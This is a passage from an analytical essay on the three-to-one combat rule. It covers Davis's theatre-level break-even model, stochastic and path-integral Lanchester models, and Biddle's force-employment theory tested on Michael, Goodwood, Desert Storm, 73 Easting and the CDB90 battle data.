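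By Hamilton's totals, the force NATO needed depended heavily on the theatre ratio it could withstand, which was unknown. If NATO could hold at 3:1, it needed 27 armoured division equivalents (ADEs) to face the Pact's 81, and its 46 were more than enough. At 2:1 it needed about 40, and at 1.5:1 it needed 54, eight more than it had. The estimates in the literature differed by far more than the one or two ADEs that American politicians were then arguing about adding or removing.

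Kupchan saw an advantage in this uncertainty. A Soviet planner had no better model than an American one, and if he could not be confident of a quick victory, he had a reason not to attack. This fits Mearsheimer's theory of deterrence better than it fits his calculations. Soviet military writers also used ratios like 3:1, which could have restrained Soviet generals who believed in them, even if the ratios were wrong. Kupchan's argument is weaker for a government that feels threatened. Richard Betts, a political scientist, noted that the chance of war depends on how dangerous both peace and war look to the attacker, and a Soviet leadership losing control of eastern Europe might have accepted worse odds.

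Mearsheimer's 3:1 ratio applied to the point of main attack, while Epstein's exchange ratio of 1.5 applied to whole armies, a difference that received too little attention. The two figures need not be competing estimates of the defender's advantage. Davis later calculated that if the break-even force ratio is 3:1 in each sector, it is typically about 1.5:1 for the theatre.

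## From one sector to a whole front: models of the rule since 1995

In his 1995 report, Davis reached his theatre figure of about 1.5:1 by assuming that the three-to-one rule held exactly in every sector of a front, then calculating the force ratio at which the two whole armies would break even. He was writing mainly for people who build military simulations and need to know when a coarse model can replace a detailed one. He also expected American forces to be on the counteroffensive in their next wars, and asked whether they would need three times the enemy's strength.

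### From the sector to the theatre

Davis divides the theatre into sectors, such as valleys with one main road each, and treats the fight in each sector as independent. Inside a sector, losses follow the square law, and a defender kills nine times as fast as an attacker, as a break-even ratio of 3:1 requires. He leaves out aircraft and long-range fire. He also assumes both sides fall back where necessary to protect their flanks, so a breakthrough in one sector does not endanger the next.

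If both armies spread themselves evenly and hold back the same share of their troops, the theatre break-even ratio is also 3:1. The attacker does better by massing on a few main sectors and only feinting on the others, to keep the defenders there from leaving. Let K be the defender's kill rate divided by the attacker's, here 9, and M the local force ratio on the main sectors. Under the square law, the exchange ratio on those sectors is K/M. Davis treats losses on the quiet sectors as negligible, so K/M is also the exchange ratio for the whole theatre. The two armies lose equal fractions when the force ratio equals the exchange ratio, so the theatre break-even ratio F is

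F = K ÷ M

An attacker who has 6:1 on his main sectors breaks even across the theatre at 9 ÷ 6, or 1.5:1. Whether an attacker with 1.5:1 overall can get 6:1 anywhere depends on how both sides distribute their troops. Davis uses these variables:

- s is the share of the front that the attacker chooses for his main attacks.
- p is the defender's strength on those sectors, as a multiple of what an even spread would put there. It is 1 if the attack is a complete surprise.
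- Q is the force ratio on the quiet sectors.
- r_A and r_D are the fractions of each army in reserve.

Adding up the attacker's front-line troops gives (1 − r_A)F = (1 − r_D)[psM + (1 − ps)Q]. At break-even M equals K/F, so

(1 − r_A)F² = (1 − r_D)[psK + (1 − ps)QF]

This is a quadratic equation for F. In Davis's nominal case, each side keeps a third of its army in reserve, and the attacker strikes on a fifth of the front and keeps two men for every three defenders elsewhere. The equation becomes F² = 1.8 + 0.53F, so F is about 1.6.

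Suppose 100,000 defenders hold ten sectors, with about 6,700 men in each and 33,000 in reserve. The attacker has 163,000 men, of whom about 109,000 are at the front. He leaves 4,400 on each of eight quiet sectors and has about 36,600 for each of the other two, which gives him a local force ratio of 5.5:1. In those two sectors he loses 1.6 men for each defender he kills. Since he has 1.6 times as many men in the theatre, both armies lose the same proportion of their men.

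Davis varied the assumptions to see what a cautious planner on each side should expect:

| Case | Share of front attacked | Attacker's reserve | Force ratio on quiet sectors | Defender's strength on main sectors (even spread = 1) | Theatre break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 20% | 33% | 0.67 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Cautious defender | 15% | 17% | 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Cautious attacker | 30% | 25% | 0.67 | 1 | 1.8 |
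| Cautious attacker, partly expected | 30% | 25% | 0.67 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

The defender keeps a third of his army in reserve in every case. Estimates of the Warsaw Pact's theatre ratio in the mid-to-late 1980s ran from about 1.5 to 2.2, which overlaps most of this range. Davis thought this overlap explained why there had been a debate.

### What moves the answer

Changing one assumption at a time in the nominal case shows which of them matter most:

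| Change to the nominal case | Theatre break-even ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6 |
| Main attacks on 10% of the front | 1.3 |
| Main attacks on 40% of the front | 2.1 |
| Main attacks on the whole front | 3.0 |
| Attacker keeps a sixth in reserve instead of a third | 1.4 |
| Defender keeps a sixth in reserve instead of a third | 1.9 |
| Defender has 1.5 times his normal strength on the main sectors | 1.9 |
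| Attacker matches the defender on the quiet sectors | 1.8 |

The share of the front attacked has the largest effect on the break-even ratio. An attacker could lower the ratio further by attacking on 2% or 3% of the front, but Davis points out that such a narrow breakthrough would leave most of the defender's army unhurt and most of his territory unconquered.

In the equation, each side also does better by sending its reserves forward, since men in reserve do not shoot. Davis keeps reserves in the model because an army without them is helpless if the enemy breaks through somewhere by chance, a possibility the equations leave out.

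Surprise enters the formula through p. If the defender sees the attack coming and doubles his strength on the main sectors, the attacker needs the same theatre ratio as if he had attacked on twice as much of the front. Davis writes that in the 1991 Gulf War, American generals knew the Iraqis had not detected the coalition's concentration, and that American air power would have stopped the Iraqis from moving troops to meet it. He thought a much smaller coalition army could have broken through. The American troops were also far more capable than the Iraqis, so the war does not test the formula.

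Breaking even across the theatre takes more men than breaking even in the main sectors. In the example with 163,000 attackers, the defenders on the two main sectors lose men more than three times as fast, proportionally, as the attackers there. To reach only 3:1 on those sectors, the attacker would need a ratio of about 1.1:1 across the theatre. He would then lose three men for each defender he killed, and his army would shrink about 2.6 times as fast as the defender's. That might be acceptable if a breakthrough ended the war within days, but would be ruinous if it did not. Davis's 1.5:1 therefore applies to a contest of attrition and is a poor guide to how many men a quick breakthrough needs.

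The assumption that feints cause almost no losses favours the attacker. If fighting in the quiet sectors were a tenth as intense as in the main ones, on the same unfavourable terms, the nominal break-even ratio would rise from 1.6 to about 1.8. At a fifth of the intensity, it would be 2.0.

The choice of the square law matters even more. Under the linear law, a local break-even ratio of 3 means that the attacker loses three men for each defender killed, however many men he brings. Concentrating his forces would then not reduce his losses, and the theatre break-even ratio would also be 3:1. Davis adopted the square law because it is easy to work with, and he called the Lanchester equations a poor basis for describing most combat. RAND's own theatre simulations used a compromise, loosely fitted to historical data, in which the ratio of the two sides' fractional losses is inversely proportional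 to the force ratio raised to the power 1.6. The exponent is 2 under the square law and 1 under the linear law. With an exponent of 1.6, the theatre break-even ratio in the nominal case is about 1.9.

Davis did not test the local 3:1 rule against battles either. The Dupuy Institute compared RAND's version of the rule, Davis's starting point, with early modern battles fought in linear formations. Only three of the twelve data points supported the rule.

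If the defender's local advantage is smaller, the theatre ratio at which the attacker breaks even also falls. The nominal figure is 1.2 if the local break-even ratio is 2:1, and about 1.0 if it is 1.5:1. In the range that Dupuy's factors give for most defended positions, an attacker with no overall superiority could therefore break even by concentrating.

Davis calculated the case in which the defender has no local advantage, as may happen in open country where both armies are moving. The attacker concentrates on 30% of the front and keeps five men for every six defenders on the rest of it. The theatre break-even ratio is then about 0.84, so an outnumbered attacker could win. The equation gives this figure if the attacker keeps a quarter of his army in reserve and the defender a third. With equal reserves it gives 0.91, so nearly half of the attacker's gain comes from holding back fewer men.

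Davis warned that an outnumbered attack of this kind is very risky, because holding actions on the quiet sectors are harder without strong positions. A decisive victory also takes many more men than breaking even. The attacker would need a ratio of about 1.3:1 to lose only a quarter as large a fraction of his force as the defender does, and about 2:1 to lose only a ninth as large a fraction.

### Why concentration wears off

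So far, the only troops fighting on the main sectors are those who started there. In a longer battle, the defender sends his reserves to the main sectors and then moves troops there from the quiet ones. Davis assumes that the reserves arrive at an even rate over a period T₁ and that the rest of the army follows over a longer period, T₂. The attacker also sends reserves and moves troops, keeping the force ratio on the quiet sectors the same.

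In his example, the attacker strikes on a fifth of the front, keeps a sixth of his army in reserve and accepts odds of 2:1 against him on the quiet sectors. Solving the break-even condition at successive stages gives:

| Stage of the battle | Share of the defender's army on the main sectors | Theatre break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 13% | 1.4 |
| Both sides have committed their reserves | 47% | 2.2 |
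| Half of the remaining defenders have moved | 73% | 2.6 |
| All the defenders have moved | 100% | 3.0 |

Once the reserves have arrived, the two armies face each other on a fifth of the front in the same proportions as in the whole theatre, and the attacker gains nothing from having chosen where to fight. A battle that ends before then has a break-even ratio near 1.4. For a longer battle, Davis averages the ratio over its duration, and the average rises steeply as the battle lengthens. The attacker can restore his advantage by massing somewhere else, but he has to keep moving faster than the defender can respond.

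The outcome therefore depends on how fast the defender can shift troops compared with how long the battle lasts. Bad roads, air attack, slow decisions, supply problems and quarrels between commanders all lengthen T₁ and T₂. Davis thought T₂ could easily be ten times T₁ in a theatre where each allied nation held its own sector, and he concluded that the theatre break-even ratio would be about 1.5, half the local one. This seems too favourable to the attacker. By his own assumptions, the arrival of the reserves alone raises the theatre ratio to about 2.2, so 1.5 applies only to a battle largely decided before they arrive.

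At lower levels, the same reasoning explains why soldiers apply the rule to both battalions and divisions. A division commander can usually move men between his battalions before the division's battle ends. An attacker who masses against one battalion soon meets troops from the others, so if the break-even ratio is 3:1 for a battalion, it is probably close to 3:1 for the division.

A defender who can break off a fight when outnumbered and resume it when help arrives gains time in the same way. Davis believed this control over the pace of battle was worth more than prepared positions and explained why field officers cared more about manoeuvre than analysts did. A defender who must hold a fixed line close to the border, as NATO planned to do, loses this control and needs more troops.

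### Random losses

Davis also pointed out that "break-even" is a poor description of a single battle at 3:1. Detailed simulations at the German armed forces' university in Munich suggested that such battles would usually end in a clear win, with each side about equally likely to be the winner. Analysts need a version of Lanchester's equations with random losses to calculate each side's chances.

The simplest version treats a battle as a series of single casualties. If the chance that the next casualty is a defender is c, the attacker's chance of winning is c times the chance of winning with one defender fewer, plus (1 − c) times the chance of winning with one attacker fewer. *Theory of Combat* shows that the linear law corresponds to a constant c. Under the square law, c is the attackers' total rate of killing divided by the total for both sides. Mathematicians call the square-law version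 with equal kill rates the OK Corral shootout, and *Discrete Lanchester attrition models* (2024) applies it to two fleets that sink each other's ships.

Take three attackers against one defender who kills nine times as fast as each of them. The chance that the defender is the next to fall is 3 ÷ (3 + 9), or 25%. If an attacker falls instead, it drops to 2 ÷ 11, and after another loss to 1 ÷ 10. The defender survives all three rounds with probability 0.75 × 0.82 × 0.9, or 55%, so the attackers win 45% of the time. Repeating the calculation for other numbers gives the attackers' chance of winning:

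| Defenders | At 2:1 | At 3:1 | At 4:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 45% | 62% |
| 3 | 14% | 45% | 75% |

Chance matters less as the numbers grow, because lucky and unlucky shots average out. With 100 defenders, the attackers' chance of winning is below 10% at 2.7:1 and above 90% at 3.3:1. That rise is much steeper than in the curve that Helmbold and Khan fitted to historical battles, which barely rose with the force ratio. Random hits cannot produce such a flat curve for forces of thousands of men. The uncertainty must come mostly from what the model treats as known, such as the kill rates, which depend on ground, surprise and troop quality.

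Kress and Talmor (1999) applied Markov models of this type to the three-to-one rule in *A new look at the 3:1 rule of combat*. In these models, the chance of each casualty depends only on how many men each side has left. Kress and Talmor built one for each of several basic combat situations. In some situations 3:1 was a reasonable requirement, while in others the attacker needed fewer men or more. They called their setting somewhat "sterile" and described their results as reasoning about an abstraction of the battlefield. Their paper therefore shows that the rule can follow from plausible assumptions, but not how often real battles meet those assumptions.

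### Limits on deployment and on losses

Atkinson and colleagues extended Kress and Talmor's treatment of forces that cannot all get into action at once. They returned to equations without chance, and allowed both sides to have limited room and limited willingness to take losses. Suppose that both sides aim accurately and that each can at first deploy only a fraction of its force, μ for the attacker and ν for the defender. The attacker withdraws when only a fraction β of his force is left, and the defender when only ρ is left. If both sides get all their remaining men into action before they reach those limits, they finish level when

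F² = K × (2ν − ν² − ρ²) ÷ (2μ − μ² − β²)

Here F is the force ratio in the battle itself and K is again the ratio of kill rates. If the defender deploys everyone and fights to the last man, the first bracket is 1. If the attacker can deploy only a third of his force and withdraws when a quarter is left, the second bracket is 0.49. He then needs 3:1 against defenders who kill only 4.4 times as fast as he does, about half the ninefold advantage the plain square law requires.

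These limits also weaken Davis's case for concentration, since he assumes everyone the attacker sends to a main sector can fight there. If only half of them could fire at once, the nominal theatre break-even ratio would start at 2.2 instead of 1.6. The crowded corridors that Mearsheimer relied on would have had this effect.

The formula can also show whether a commander with little room gains more from an extra tank or from room to deploy one more. If he fights to the last tank, his strength is proportional to 2BN − N², where B is the number of tanks he has and N the number he can deploy at once. Extra room helps more until he can deploy half his force, and from then on an extra tank helps more. With ten tanks and room for three, the expression equals 51. Room for a fourth raises it to 64, while an eleventh tank in reserve raises it only to 57. With ten tanks and room for six, it equals 84.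 Room for a seventh raises it to 91, while an eleventh tank raises it to 96.

Poor visibility helps the side with less room to deploy. Suppose an attacker can deploy a quarter of his force and a defender half, with equal kill rates. If both can tell live targets from dead ones, the attacker needs 1.3 times the defender's numbers, but if neither can, he needs only 1.1 times. The side with more guns in action loses more by wasting fire on wrecks. This gives an attacker in a narrow approach another reason to use smoke.

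Atkinson and colleagues do not test their model on a set of battles. Armies do not record the fraction of a force that could deploy or the losses a commander would have accepted, so an analyst would have to infer both from the outcome, as Dupuy inferred his combat effectiveness values.

### The rule as a path integral

Liang and Zhong (2025), in *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule*, use a method from statistical physics. They treat the strengths of the two armies as the positions of two particles that push on each other according to the square law while random forces also move them. Each path the particles could take is one possible history of the battle. A Wiener path integral adds up the probabilities of all the paths between a starting point and an end point, and Liang and Zhong approximate the sum by finding the most likely path numerically.

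Each battle starts with 60 attackers and 20 defenders. With kill rates of 1 for the attacker and 9 for the defender, the square law predicts 33 attackers and 11 defenders at time 0.2. The path integral gives a wide spread of outcomes, and the square law's prediction lies in the most probable region.

They then calculate which side is favoured for different kill rates and tolerances of loss. If both sides give up after losing the same fraction of their men, whether 30% or 90%, the fight is even when the defenders kill nine times as fast. If the attacker gives up after losing 30% and the defender only after 50%, the ordinary square law makes the fight even at a kill-rate ratio of 6.1, as does Atkinson and colleagues' formula when everyone can deploy. Against defenders who kill nine times as fast, this attacker would need about 3.6:1. With random forces added, the defender kept the advantage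 even at kill-rate ratios somewhat below 6.1.

These calculations start from a 3:1 force ratio and the kill rates that would make it a draw, so the paper does not explain why defenders should kill nine times as fast. Its "winning probability" compares, at each moment, the chance that the defender is at his breaking point while the attacker is still above his own with the chance of the reverse. It drifts towards 50% over time whichever side is stronger, so it is not the chance that the attacker eventually wins.

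The size of the random forces is also doubtful. Liang and Zhong derive it by giving each soldier a risk equal to the whole army's rate of loss and then adding the soldiers' risks together, which makes the random swings about eight times too large for an army of 60 men. Chance therefore matters as much in their model for an army of 60,000 as for a platoon, whereas in a model of single random casualties it would almost disappear for the larger army. Swings that large could represent bad weather or a commander's mistake, which affect a whole army at once, and they would fit the flat historical curve better. But Liang and Zhong did not derive them that way, and they did not compare the model with any battles.

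## Biddle's evidence on how armies use their forces, 1990s to 2012

The models in the previous section take the defender's advantage as given. Stephen Biddle, who had pointed out in 1988 that the balance in Epstein's model is unstable, tried to explain where the advantage comes from and why it is large in some battles and missing in others. His explanation was *force employment*, the doctrine and tactics by which an army uses its troops and weapons.

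Biddle (1989), in *The State of Knowledge on the Determinants of Offensiveness and Defensiveness*, surveyed earlier theories of what makes attacks succeed and found almost none precise enough for evidence to refute. Some theories stressed the share of offensive weapons in each army, some stressed numbers, as the three-to-one rule does, and others stressed how each side used its forces. Writers in the last group held that a deep defence with counterattacks blunts an offensive, while a shallow and passive defence encourages one. Biddle found a form of this view in Clausewitz. He argued that when Clausewitz called defence the stronger form of war, he meant a defence that strikes back once the attacker is worn out, and that a defender who only waits in his trenches gives up much of that strength.

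### The modern system

Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) developed this idea into a theory of land warfare since about 1900. It covers wars in which armies fight over territory, but not guerrilla war, naval war or the bombing of civilians. Biddle argues that by 1914 artillery and machine guns had made it suicidal for large groups of men to move in the open, and that later weapons only increased the distance at which exposed troops could be killed. By 1918 the armies on the Western Front had converged on a set of methods for surviving this fire, which Biddle calls the *modern system*.

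At the level of single fights, it consists of six methods that attackers and defenders both use:

| Method | What the troops do | Why they lose fewer men |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | Stay behind or below something solid | Earth and walls stop bullets and shell fragments |
| Concealment | Stay out of sight, using woods, camouflage, smoke or darkness | The enemy cannot aim at them |
| Dispersion | Spread out | Each shell reaches fewer men |
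| Suppression | Fire at enemy positions to stop the enemy shooting, even if they hit nobody | Fewer enemy weapons are firing while other troops move |
| Independent manoeuvre by small units | Move in small groups whose junior leaders choose the route | A small group can use a ditch or a fold in the ground that could not hide a battalion |
| Combined arms | Use infantry, tanks, artillery and aircraft together | Each arm deals with the threats that another handles badly |

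A rough calculation shows how much dispersion can reduce casualties. Suppose a shell kills or wounds everyone within 30 metres, and 30 men are spread over a square 100 metres on each side. The shell covers 28% of the square and hits eight or nine of them. If the same men are spread over a square 300 metres on each side, it hits about one. Concealment, in Lanchester's terms, forces the enemy to replace aimed fire with unaimed fire, which he has to spread over all the ground where men might be.

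The methods depend on one another. Dispersed men are hard to command, so their junior leaders have to make decisions themselves. Men moving between cover are exposed for a few seconds, so another group has to suppress the enemy while they move. All this takes time, so an army using the modern system advances at a moderate pace. It could go faster by driving down the road, but it would lose far more men.

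At the level of a whole operation, the two sides need different methods. The defender arranges his positions in depth and keeps a large share of his troops in reserve. The attacker then has to fight through many kilometres of defended ground, which gives the defender time to move his reserves where they are needed and counterattack. Depth and reserves also leave fewer men in the forward positions, where the attacker's opening bombardment is heaviest.

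The attacker uses what Biddle calls *differential concentration*, massing his troops on a narrow front and accepting the risk of being weak elsewhere, as in Davis's model. He can then try to break through the whole defended zone into the enemy's rear, where he can destroy headquarters and supplies and end the campaign quickly. Or he can take a limited piece of ground, stop, and prepare for the counterattack. The limited attack gains less but is less likely to leave tired troops stranded in open country beyond the range of their own guns.

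Armies have known about these methods since 1918, and Biddle explains why many do not use them. One reason is that the modern system takes long training, which short-service conscripts do not get. A dictator who fears a coup may not want junior officers who act on their own initiative, and class or ethnic divisions can destroy the trust that decentralised command requires. Defence in depth also means giving up territory at the start of a war. NATO had this problem in West Germany, where its policy of defending close to the border conflicted with defence in depth.

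### What the formal model predicts

The appendix to *Military Power* sets out Biddle's theory as a mathematical model. Its inputs are each side's troop strength and technology and the choices each commander makes, including how wide a front the attacker assaults, how fast he advances, what fraction of his troops he exposes, how deep the defence is, and how quickly the defender's reserves can move. From these, Biddle calculates the ground the attacker gains, the casualties, and how long the fighting lasts. He treats the commanders' choices as a game and looks for a *saddle point*, a pair of plans that neither commander can improve on by changing only his own.

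Much of the outcome depends on whether the attacker gets through the defended zone before the defender's reserves arrive. Suppose the reserves need three days to arrive in strength, and a careful attacker advances five kilometres a day. If the zone is 15 kilometres deep, he reaches the far side just as the reserves arrive. If it is only six kilometres deep, he gets through in little more than a day and has almost two days to do damage before the reserves can stop him. An attacker who moves faster exposes more of his men. Davis's model also included the time that reserves take to arrive, but not the depth of the defence, which determines how long the attacker needs to get through.

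Biddle's most important claim for the three-to-one rule is that extra attackers help only if they survive long enough to use their weapons. The figures in the following example are invented. Attackers have to pass ten defended positions. Those who use cover and suppression lose 5% of their remaining men at each position, while those who advance in the open lose 30%. About 600 of every 1,000 men using cover get through, compared with 28 of every 1,000 in the open, so it would take about 21,000 men in the open to get 600 through. The example exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because it ignores the way a larger force divides the defenders' fire.

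The model's predictions depend on which side uses the modern system. If only the attacker does, he should break through quickly and with few losses, even with fewer or older weapons. If only the defender does, the attacker should suffer heavy losses and gain little ground, and neither better weapons nor superior numbers should help him much. If both do, superior numbers should matter, and the results should have changed little since 1918 despite the improvement in weapons. Better technology mostly makes exposure more dangerous, so the gap between armies that can use the modern system and armies that cannot should have grown.

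This contrasts with Lanchester's square law, in which doubling an army's numbers always doubles the losses it inflicts in a day. Biddle's model is closer to Dupuy's, because both adjust numbers for the circumstances of the battle. But Dupuy multiplied a side's strength by the same factor for a prepared defence however large the attacking force was, whereas in Biddle's theory the defender's tactics also change how much each additional attacker adds to the attacking force's strength.

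### Michael, Goodwood and Desert Storm

Biddle tested the theory on three operations from wars with very different weapons. Historians still argue about many of the numbers, so the figures in this table are approximate:

| Operation | Attacker's numerical advantage | How each side fought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael, March–April 1918 | Small across the theatre; between 2:1 and 3:1 in divisions on the front attacked | Germans used the new tactics; British defence was shallow | Advance of up to 60 km; about a quarter of a million men lost on each side |
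| Goodwood, July 1944 | Between 2:1 and 3:1 in tanks, with overwhelming air support | British tanks advanced exposed on a narrow front; German defence was deep and well hidden | Advance of about 11 km; more than 300 British tanks knocked out |
| Desert Storm, January–February 1991 | Between 1.5:1 and 4:1 in troops across the theatre, depending on the estimate of Iraqi strength | Coalition used the modern system; Iraqis did not | Coalition retook Kuwait after 100 hours of ground fighting and lost about 240 killed |

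The theories Biddle was attacking, which credit tanks and aircraft with restoring the attacker's chances, would predict failure for Michael, in which the Germans had few tanks, and success for Goodwood, in which the British had more than they could easily fit onto the battlefield. The opposite happened in each case, even though the cases seem to favour those theories, as the reviewer in the Ashbrook Center's *Transformation* observed. The German attackers of 1918 moved in small groups behind a carefully planned bombardment, and the British defenders had placed too many troops forward and kept too few in reserve.

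The main alternative explanations for the German breakthrough are thick fog on the first morning, which certainly helped, and the sheer number of German troops. The numbers are less convincing, because the British and French also had a large local superiority when they attacked over some of the same ground on the Somme in 1916, and they advanced about ten kilometres in four and a half months. Even so, Michael was a limited success, as the Germans could not turn their breakthrough into a decisive victory and by 1918 could not replace the men they had lost.

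At Goodwood, three British armoured divisions attacked out of a small bridgehead near Caen after one of the heaviest air bombardments of the war. The tanks went ahead with too little infantry, across open ground, towards hidden anti-tank guns and reserves that lay beyond the area the bombers had hit. Biddle disputes two explanations that historians have given for the result. One is that German tanks were superior, and the other is General Bernard Montgomery's later claim that he had only wanted to keep German armour away from the Americans further west. Even if Montgomery's claim was true, the losses show how vulnerable exposed tanks were to this kind of defence, however many attacked.

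The Germans fought better than the British in both battles, so the two cases fit the claim that German soldiers were simply better about as well as they fit Biddle's theory. Dupuy's figure for that superiority, 1.2, is much too small to account for such different results at similar local odds. But two battles are not enough to separate the effect of German tactics from that of German training, leadership and experience, much of which Biddle's theory treats as the ability to carry out the tactics.

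Desert Storm was the American-led campaign to drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Fewer than one in 3,000 of the coalition's 795,000 troops were killed. Most writers credited the coalition's advanced technology, and the main alternative explanation was Iraqi failings, including weak morale, poor leadership and a shortage of men. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) argued that these explanations were wrong. He noted that many Iraqi tanks survived the six weeks of bombing and that some Iraqi units fought back when the ground attack reached them. American marines with much older tanks also had very low losses, which technology alone does not explain.

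Biddle concluded that weapons and tactics together produced the result. The coalition's weapons were extremely destructive against troops who exposed themselves, and the Iraqis exposed themselves while the coalition's troops did not. If so, planners can learn little from the campaign about what the same weapons would do against a skilled defender. The war could not be rerun with better Iraqi tactics, so Biddle used a simulation.

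### The Battle of 73 Easting

The Battle of 73 Easting is named after a line on the map in the Iraqi desert where American armoured cavalry met part of Iraq's Republican Guard on 26 February 1991. One American troop with nine tanks destroyed dozens of Iraqi armoured vehicles in under an hour without losing a tank. After the war, American researchers reconstructed the fight in unusual detail. Biddle loaded their data into *Janus*, a US Army simulation that tracks individual vehicles and uses chance to decide whether each shot hits.

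In the base case, with both sides fighting as they had in 1991, the Americans lost two armoured vehicles. The real Iraqi defenders had failed to get warning of the attack and had prepared their positions badly, with many tanks behind banks of loose sand that stood out against the flat desert and did not stop American shells. When Biddle corrected these mistakes and brought the defences up to the standard of the modern system, average American losses rose to 48.3 vehicles, although the number of vehicles and the weapons on each side had not changed.

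Correcting only one of the mistakes did not save the Iraqis, because the Americans could exploit whichever exposure remained. In other runs Biddle took away American advantages such as thermal sights, which let crews see through darkness and blowing sand, and the Iraqi mistakes then had different consequences. This supports his claim that technology and tactics interact, so that a defender can survive errors against older weapons that would destroy him against newer ones.

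The results also give a rough idea of how much the break-even force ratio can change. Suppose Iraqi losses were about the same in both versions, which is plausible if the Americans still overran the position. The exchange ratio would then be 24 times higher against the improved defence. The break-even force ratio would rise by a factor of 24 under the linear law and by the square root of that, about five, under the square law. Dupuy's factors for different kinds of position and ground vary much less. His highest combined figure, 2.4, is only 1.7 times his lowest.

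A simulation is weaker evidence than a battle, however, because its results depend on what its programmers assumed about detection and accuracy. Janus reproduced the real outcome closely, but in that fight almost every American shot hit and the Iraqis hit almost nothing. A model can get such an extreme case right and still be badly wrong about the more even fight Biddle needed it for. The factor of 24 is therefore a sign that the effect can be very large, but not a measurement of its size.

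### Tests on many wars and battles

In *Military Power*, Biddle also looked at whether the stronger side usually wins. He used data from the Correlates of War project, which political scientists use widely. The data include population, military spending, troop numbers and an index that combines such measures. He found that predicting a win for the stronger state by these measures was little better than tossing a coin. Helmbold and Khan had found the force ratio almost as unhelpful for predicting who would win single battles.

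He then ran tests on the wars, on the battles in CDB90, the Army database that grew out of Dupuy's records, and on MILTECH, a set of data on weapons. None of these sources records how armies used their forces, so he tested his theory indirectly, by looking for patterns that should appear if it were right. For example, if better weapons widen the gap between armies that use the modern system and armies that do not, battle results should have become more varied over time. He checked this with a Goldfeld–Quandt test, which compares the scatter in two parts of a data set. In other tests he used an army's nationality as a substitute for its skill.

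Most of the predictions Biddle derived from theories of numbers or technology failed, while most of those from his own theory held up at least partly. This pattern across three sets of data is useful support for his theory, but Biddle chose the predictions himself, and someone who believed in the importance of numbers might have derived different ones. Nationality is also a very rough proxy for tactics, since American and Iraqi armies differ in wealth, education and much else.

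In *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, Biddle and the political scientist Stephen Long examined the CDB90 battles in more detail. They mainly asked whether democracies fight better than other states, but their results also bear on the three-to-one rule because they included numerical strength as a possible explanation. They started with 419 battles since 1900 and removed 38 duplicates, in which HERO had recorded one fight both for a large formation and for its parts. Missing data left 223 battles for the main tests.

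They measured the outcome with the exchange ratio and did not use the database's verdicts on who had won. Their examples show why. In 1944 the Germans eventually overran the American defenders of St Vith, in the Ardennes, but the defence delayed them for days, so both sides could claim some success. For numbers, Biddle and Long used the attacker's share of all the troops in the battle, which is 0.5 at a force ratio of 1:1 and 0.75 at 3:1. They fitted three equations, each with different additional variables:

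| Variables in the equation besides numbers | Effect of the attacker's share of troops on the logarithm of the exchange ratio | Standard error | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, democracy | 0.36 | 0.29 | 4% |
| The same, plus schooling and coups | 0.15 | 0.31 | 8% |
| The same, plus culture | 0.51 | 0.33 | 42% |

The effect of numbers was not statistically significant in any of the equations. Attackers with a larger share of the troops lost slightly more men for each defender lost, the opposite of what one would expect if superior numbers reduced losses. Under the square law, going from 1:1 to 3:1 should cut the exchange ratio by two-thirds. Even an estimate two standard errors below the lowest one in the table would imply a cut of only about a quarter. The results fit the linear law better, since under that law numbers have no effect on the exchange ratio.

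Biddle and Long report that the logarithm of the exchange ratio averages zero, so the typical attacker lost about one man for each defender lost. If the exchange ratio hardly depends on the numbers on each side, the average break-even force ratio in these battles was about 1:1, as it was in the data of Fain and of Helmbold and Khan. The same selection effect probably explains this result.

The identity of the states fighting did predict losses. Attackers with better-educated populations lost fewer men per defender lost, while attackers from states that had recently suffered more coups than their opponents lost more. The largest effects came from variables for culture, which Biddle and Long classified by each country's main religion. Israeli attacks on Arab armies and American attacks on Japanese and North Korean ones had far lower exchange ratios than the other variables would predict. These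 groups contain very few countries, however, and Biddle and Long warned that something other than culture might distinguish them. Like Dupuy's combat effectiveness value, the variables show that one army did better than another but not why.

### How good the evidence is

Biddle and Long argued that errors in the CDB90 database made it harder to find real effects but did not create false ones. That is right about random errors in the casualty figures. Random errors in the troop strengths are more harmful, because they put battles at the wrong force ratio and so pull the estimated effect of numbers towards zero. This matters because CDB90 has so many errors. In 1984, Army historians checked 159 entries for eight battles in an early version and judged 67% wrong and another 18% questionable. When Biddle and Long checked 33 entries, six were off by at least 20%.

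The finding that numbers had no significant effect is therefore less secure than the finding that the states' characteristics did. Biddle and Long accepted that null results from noisy data carry less weight. They also mentioned two other studies of the same database that found a larger role for numbers. Those studies measured outcomes as victory or defeat, included battles before 1900, and relied on HERO's ratings of morale and surprise, which Biddle and Long considered too subjective.

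*Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013), a study of wars between states, compared wealth, democracy and military capability and found that relative military capability was the strongest and most consistent predictor of victory. This contradicts Biddle's comparison with a coin toss more directly than it contradicts his theory of battle, because a larger state can lose most of the battles and still outlast a smaller one by replacing its losses. Biddle and Long described this as an expensive way to win. The two results for wars can't both be right in general, and the difference probably comes from which wars each study included and how it measured strength.

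The most serious problem for Biddle is measurement. An analyst can count tanks before a war, but he has to judge whether an army conceals its positions well or lets its sergeants make decisions. If he judges after the battle, he may see good tactics in the army that won. Dupuy's combat effectiveness values had this weakness in an extreme form, since he calculated them from the results. Biddle's defence is that, rather than simply rating an army's skill, he looks for specific practices that other researchers can check against the records, such as whether the defender dug in its tanks or posted troops to give warning. Some ambiguity remains, because most armies use part of the modern system and the theory has no simple way to add up the parts.

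In *What Determines Military Victory?* (2012), the political scientists Ryan Grauer and Michael Horowitz tested the modern system in its own right. They studied performance on the battlefield, whereas most statistical work had studied who won wars. Such a test requires people to grade the tactics of many armies, and its value depends on the graders not knowing who won and on different graders agreeing. These conditions are hard to meet for famous battles, because the histories that graders use were mostly written to explain the result.

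Kugler (2005), whose model Posen had used, judged *Military Power* a worthy book in a review and described its theory as giving force employment as big a role as numbers and technology. Biddle makes a stronger claim, that nobody can predict the effects of numbers and technology without knowing how both sides fight. The statistical evidence better supports Kugler's milder version. It shows that something about armies besides their size matters a great deal, but only the case studies and the simulation show that this factor is tactics.

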